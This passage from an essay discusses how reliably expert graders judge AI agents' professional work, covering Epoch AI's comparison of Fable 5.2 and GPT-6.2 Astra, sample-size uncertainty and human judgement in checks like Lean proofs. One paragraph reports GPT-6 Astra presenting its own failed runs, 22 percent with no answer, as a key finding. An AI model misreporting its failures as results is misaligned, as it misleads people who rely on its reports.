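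Some verdicts are harder to confirm than others. When Scale AI analysed failed submissions from 2025, 35.7 percent included incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos and empty folders. Confirming that a folder is empty takes no expertise. But 45.6 percent had quality problems, meaning that the evaluators thought a client wouldn't accept the work. If newer agents rarely submit empty folders, their scores depend more on evaluators' judgements of quality.

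One could test the rating by sending the work to clients who had commissioned similar projects and seeing whether they would pay for it. One could also hire a second professional for some of the projects and present their work as an agent's. If the second professional is as good as the first and ties are rare, their work should succeed about half the time. A system as good as the professionals would then score about 50 percent, not 100. If the second professional succeeded only 20 percent of the time, the evaluators would seem to be favouring the work they knew as the gold standard, which would also make the agents' scores too low.

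### A research group's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI's graders had an advantage over most raters because they were judging work that the organisation does itself. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

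An index can easily miss a difference like this because it averages across abilities. Lee breaks down the index for two earlier models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, while much office work involves judging what a reader needs.

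Some of the faults the graders found are matters of fact. In one experiment from the October round, described by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who checked only whether the report had a clear finding would have given the report credit. The graders also found Fable 5.1's chart for the same round too cluttered. That is more a matter of opinion, but Epoch could test it by timing readers as they looked up a value in the chart.

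Epoch has also acted on its ratings, which provides a modest check on how well they predict. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. If staff later had to redo the charts, they would learn that the standard had been too low.

But the 17-point gap may reflect Epoch's tasks as much as the models. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on other tests of professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, which tests multistep professional work. OpenAI was advertising its own product, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also ranked Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. They did, however, call it bad at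 software engineering.

Epoch's test is much smaller. Its October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round had about as many, and Fable's lead varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average lead would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the uncertainty would be about 20 points, and a 17-point gap could be luck. More graders wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, just as a second rater added little to the email scores.

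Epoch's result is therefore good evidence that expert graders can find serious faults that a benchmark index doesn't reflect, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better model for office work in general. To test the graders, Epoch could mix some of its employees' work with the models' and have a second group of experts grade everything without knowing who or what produced it. If the employees' work also failed, the graders' standard would be stricter than the one Epoch applies to its staff.

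### Does every check rest on human judgement?

A sceptic could say that these checks still rely on human judgement, only at a different step. Someone has to write the hidden tests for a program, decide that a change in a trainee's behaviour is good, and choose which errors to plant. Even a Lean proof depends on a reader. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a software company's website, points out that the computer confirms only the statement written in Lean. A person still has to check that this statement means the same as the conjecture in the paper's title. If it doesn't, the theorem is true but isn't the one claimed, and Lean shows no error message.

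These checks still depend on human judgement, but the judgements that remain can be much easier than the ones they replace. Comparing one statement with another is usually less work than following a hundred pages of argument, and several people can do it independently. Thermometers improved on human judgement in the same way. If someone has had one hand in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water will feel cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer resolves the conflict, even though a person has to read it, because people are far better at reading a number off a scale than at judging warmth by touch.

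Using several checks also helps if their judgements tend to go wrong for different reasons. A programmer who writes hidden tests may forget an unusual case, but the code's polish can't influence them, because they haven't seen the code. If raters and later users judge a program good and it also passes the hidden tests, a single mistake is unlikely to explain the agreement. In the speed-dating experiment, people and ChatGPT could not check each other in this way, because both relied on the same false cue.

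The sceptic's point is stronger when no easier judgement is available. A theorem's importance depends partly on whether other mathematicians come to use it, so its citations in twenty years will provide some evidence. But mathematicians may neglect a deep result or pursue a fashionable one, and somebody would have to judge whether they had done so.
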